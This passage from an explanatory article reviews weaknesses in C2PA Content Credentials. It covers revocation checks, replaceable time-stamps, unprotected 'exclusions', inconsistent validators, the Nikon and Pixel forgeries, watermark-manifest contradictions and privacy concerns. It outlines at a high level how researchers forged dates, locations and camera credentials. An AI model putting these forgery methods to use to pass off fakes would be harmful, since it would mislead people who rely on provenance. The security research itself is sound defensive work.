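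Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the providers it examined appeared to have no public detection tool. Only one of the other providers' tools correctly identified every test image from its own company's generator.

The rules for platforms could have more effect, because they apply at the stage where the Post's test video lost its credential. From January, large platforms in California may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a recognised standard, where keeping it is technically feasible.

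## How far can a Content Credential be trusted?

Even if a credential survives the upload and a validator reports it as valid, C2PA deliberately leaves the reader to judge whether the signer's statements are true.

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), a report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, describes a media company that announced a video-verification process using Content Credentials and later had to correct one of its "verified" videos. The company had mistakenly vouched for a video that a social media user had misleadingly edited to include parts of an older, unrelated one, an error no signature could have revealed.

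C2PA has always acknowledged this limit. A more damaging criticism is that the credentials do not reliably show even what they are meant to show, which is who signed a file and what has changed.

### An independent security study

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one at the US National Security Agency. The other, Neal Krawetz, runs the photo-analysis service FotoForensics and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

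Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance program. They also took pictures with a Google Pixel 10 and ran sample files through public validators. For the formal analysis, they used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that works out the ways a protocol can run when an attacker can intercept and alter messages. This can expose a flaw in the protocol itself, which would affect even a product that follows it perfectly.

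They attribute two security goals to C2PA and argue that any provenance system also needs three more.

| Goal | Origin | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the credential | C2PA | Validators may accept a certificate that its issuer has revoked |
| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
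| Timestamp agreement: signer and validator agree on the date | Proposed by the study | Someone can replace the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency: validators with the same rules and trust lists agree | Proposed by the study | Conforming validators contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect a change anywhere in the file | Proposed by the study | Signers can leave parts of the file unprotected |

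Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. Two months earlier, the announcement of a talk by Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) was more favorable, stating that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The formal models had shown that if a validator accepts a claim, the signer did make those assertions.

The two verdicts can be reconciled because the favourable one depends on the right person controlling the signing key, while the April one concerns what happens when that control is lost. An attacker without a usable key still cannot change the assertions in an intact manifest undetected, so "none of the five" makes the system sound weaker against an ordinary forger than it is. But keys leak and cameras have bugs, so a signature system needs a way to recover when that happens.

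### Revoked certificates and the Nikon case

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Adam Horshack soon showed that the camera could sign an AI-generated image, giving a fake the credentials of a real photograph. Nikon suspended the service and, in November, revoked the camera's certificate.

Anyone who checked the fake after the revocation should have seen a warning. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the fake in two conforming validators, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so even a reader who saw the invalid result did not learn the most important reason for it.

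C2PA's security guidance makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, for privacy reasons. Under the only method C2PA allows, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, software sends a query about a particular certificate, so the organisation that answers can learn which certificates people are looking up. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a revocation list, which C2PA forbids, would be more private, because a validator would download the whole list and search it locally without revealing which file it was checking. Such lists can grow long and go out of date between downloads, but those seem smaller problems than not checking at all.

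Checking whether a certificate has been revoked would not settle every case. The certificate may have been used to sign thousands of genuine photographs before anyone discovered the fault. Rejecting them all would deprive honest photographers of their credentials, while accepting everything signed before the revocation would also let early fakes through. Careful developers could reasonably disagree about which to do, but there is no good reason to hide the revocation from the reader.

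### Dates and locations

A weakness in the design lets someone replace the time-stamp without breaking the signature. In the flood example, the phone's signature protects the photograph and an outside authority's time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing that the phone signs refers to the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the time-stamp on an image, and the CAI's Verify site displayed the new date without a warning that it might not be the original.

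A replacement timestamp from an honest authority can only make the signature look newer than it is. That would still help someone pass off a photo of last month's flood as one taken this morning. The study recommends putting signed evidence of the time among the assertions, where the signature would cover it.

In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, security researcher David Buchanan (2026) showed that a picture can also be made to look older than it is. On 2 October he published an image of winning lottery numbers with a time-stamp from hours before the draw. He used "exclusions", parts of a file that the specification lets a signer leave out of the signature calculations, so his method does not require a faulty time-stamp authority.

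Exclusions have legitimate uses. They make room for the manifest and let a photographer delete a location later without invalidating the whole credential. The Pixel 10 Pro therefore leaves its GPS data unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, showed the false location without detecting the change. Someone could change the location in the picture of the flooded street to another city in the same way, and every hash would still match.

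The study suggests using additional signatures to handle such deletions. Until something like that is in place, a valid credential may not cover every detail a validator displays. It may protect a news photograph's date and location, which are often what people most want to know, less well than its pixels.

### Credentials that expire

Some credentials fail even though nobody has changed the file. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed its own media in a pilot, and one of the images validated in January 2025. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that the same unchanged file failed in both the CAI's Verify and Adobe's Inspect.

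They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They say US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months, certain financial records for 25 months and files on political advertising for two years. A credential that fails after one year is of little use for any of these. It could also do harm, because a reader may think the failure means someone tampered with an official record.

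The standard uses an optional time-stamp to guard against expiry, so archives depend heavily on the part of the system that the formal analysis found weakest. An election office would be wise to keep the original file and its own records of the signing time.

### What certification proves

The Content Authenticity Initiative wrote in its January 2026 review that the conformance program "ensures that implementations of the standard behave consistently and predictably". The Nikon result is hard to reconcile with this claim. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that widely used validators could disagree about whether AI had generated an image.

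The specification is part of the problem, because two developers can follow it and still build validators that give different results for the same file. Golaszewski and Krawetz point out that claims did not record which version of the standard they followed, that validators may ignore malformed fields, and that it can be unclear which manifest in a file is the current one.

The certification program did little to catch this. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on companies' own reports. Nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. The study tested version 0.1 of the program, so this criticism would be weaker if C2PA has since introduced the independent assessments it was planning.

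The program requires more of products that create credentials, but even its top rating, which Google's Pixel Camera app has earned, does not rule out forgery. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), Buchanan published an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from that app. He also posted a YouTube video that the site labeled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

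The forgery required control of the phone's operating system. Buchanan argues that this problem has no realistic fix on Android, because nobody can patch hardware flaws in phones people already own. Google acknowledged the vulnerability but judged a fix infeasible. A camera credential probably still stops casual fakes, since most people won't take over a phone's operating system to make one. It is much weaker evidence that a photo is real when the photo could come from a government or a determined fraudster, who may have the most to gain from a convincing fake.

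### Repairs and replies

Golaszewski and colleagues write that C2PA and Google adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification and in the Pixel 10 Pro. The first Pixel 10 software, for example, had followed the specification but left important metadata out of its signed claims. Version 2.4, released the same month as the study, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

It is unclear whether version 2.5 does better. It came out after the study and a week after Buchanan's lottery picture, so neither tested it. Any fix would also take time to reach readers, because older products will stay in use long after C2PA changes the rules.

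Neither Adobe nor C2PA appears to have published a detailed reply to the study. The closest is an earlier interview with the World Privacy Forum, in which a leading C2PA drafter said that most demonstrations of forged credentials reflected faults in products rather than in the specification, and might have involved older versions. That fairly describes the fault in Nikon's camera, but it doesn't address the complaints about revocation, time-stamps and exclusions, because there the specification itself permits the weak behaviour.

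Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. That advice seems right for a court asked to accept a date or location because a validator displayed it, but it is probably too strict for a newsroom that treats the credential as one clue and also contacts the photographer.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

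Adding a watermark may help with some of these problems by giving the reader a second signal, but only if somebody compares it with the Content Credential. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody compares them.

They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark developed at Meta. They then used the CAI's free software to sign each image in two ways. The accurate manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one recorded an edit in a photo editor and left out the digitalSourceType field, which would have disclosed the AI origin.

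Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks on all 500 images. The researchers then ran one image through the CAI's Verify site with each manifest. With the honest manifest, Verify identified the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the same pixels as human-edited and did not mention AI. The only warning in either case was about an unrecognised certificate issuer, which appeared because the researchers had made their own certificate and would not have appeared with a trusted one.

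The watermark contradicting the manifest was present throughout. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits in an image, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if the detector recovered at least about three quarters of them. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, or 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, so 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above average. In the watermarked images, the detector recovered 99.9% of the bits on average, and it still recovered at least 90% in every image after JPEG compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

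Nemecek and colleagues then tested a simple audit that flags any image with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that does not disclose AI. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with misleading manifests. The test conditions were favorable, since the researchers chose a strong watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. If a forger removed the watermark first, the audit would not flag the image.

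The audit could also raise false alarms. As the paper describes it, the software looks for the label used for wholly AI-generated media, so it might flag the flood photograph, whose editor honestly disclosed that AI had removed only a van. A person would need to check the flagged files. This is roughly the approach Jia and colleagues favor, in which a conflict gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

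Nemecek and colleagues say that the specification permits a signer to omit the AI disclosure, though C2PA's implementation guidance requires a source type when a manifest records newly created content. The misleading manifest avoided this requirement by describing the AI image as an edit, so the signer made a false statement as well as omitting the disclosure. Verify still had no way to detect the false statement. The researchers suggest that signing software should look for existing watermarks before it issues a new manifest.

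### Privacy and identity

Security researchers mostly want manifests to contain more protected information, while privacy advocates worry about how much they already contain. The World Privacy Forum notes that a manifest can include exact coordinates, times, equipment details and a list of edits. A website's label may show only a little of this, but the companies that handle the file can read all the unredacted information.

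C2PA's main answer is that people can choose what to disclose. Its specification advises letting creators control which provenance data a product includes, and the identity assertion is optional. C2PA also allows redaction, so a photographer could remove the location from an earlier manifest.

The World Privacy Forum explains that redaction has limits. Nobody may redact the record of actions, such as crops and colour changes, because C2PA considers it essential to a file's history. The manifest must also record that something was redacted, and often what kind of information is missing. These rules help detect dishonest edits, but a note that someone removed a location may draw attention to a source in danger. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of potential harms that redacted information may remain accessible in some cases.

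Content Credentials are optional under the standard, but they can be hard to refuse in practice. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it, and she later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously.

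Governments could apply stronger pressure. C2PA's harms assessment, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, warns that a state could issue certificates to all its citizens and that laws could attach journalists' identities to what they post. C2PA can advise against such uses but cannot stop them.

Good engineering can reduce the privacy risk. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust to your images* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), written by two Google employees, says the Pixel 10's certificates are designed so that outsiders cannot use them to link photographs to each other or to the person who took them. That protects Pixel owners from one kind of tracking, but it does not help people whose editing software adds their name. The standard leaves much of the privacy protection to each product's maker.

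### Signers whom validators do not recognise

The World Privacy Forum also reports concerns that trust lists could penalise creators if validators do not recognise their credentials. Pictures from one election observation mission triggered warnings about an "unknown" origin because the mission's certificates were not on the approved list. An electoral researcher who had used C2PA on the mission said the warnings would confuse people and make them distrust the pictures. One camera maker planned to offer its C2PA features only to selected media outlets.

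Small publishers would probably be among the worst affected, though the report does not single them out. A large broadcaster can pay staff to handle certificates and conformance, while a local news site may have nobody to do it. Small publishers can get around this by using a conforming product whose maker already has a trusted certificate. The credential would then name the product's maker as the signer, which is less useful to a publisher trying to build its own reputation.

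C2PA has since answered part of the criticism. The criteria for joining the interim list were not public when the World Privacy Forum finished its research in mid-2025, but the newer list has a published certificate policy. The distinction between "valid" and "trusted" should also keep an unfamiliar signer from looking like a forger, but an example in the design guidance that the World Privacy Forum reviewed used the same "invalid" label for a maliciously altered file and for a file whose signer was not trusted.
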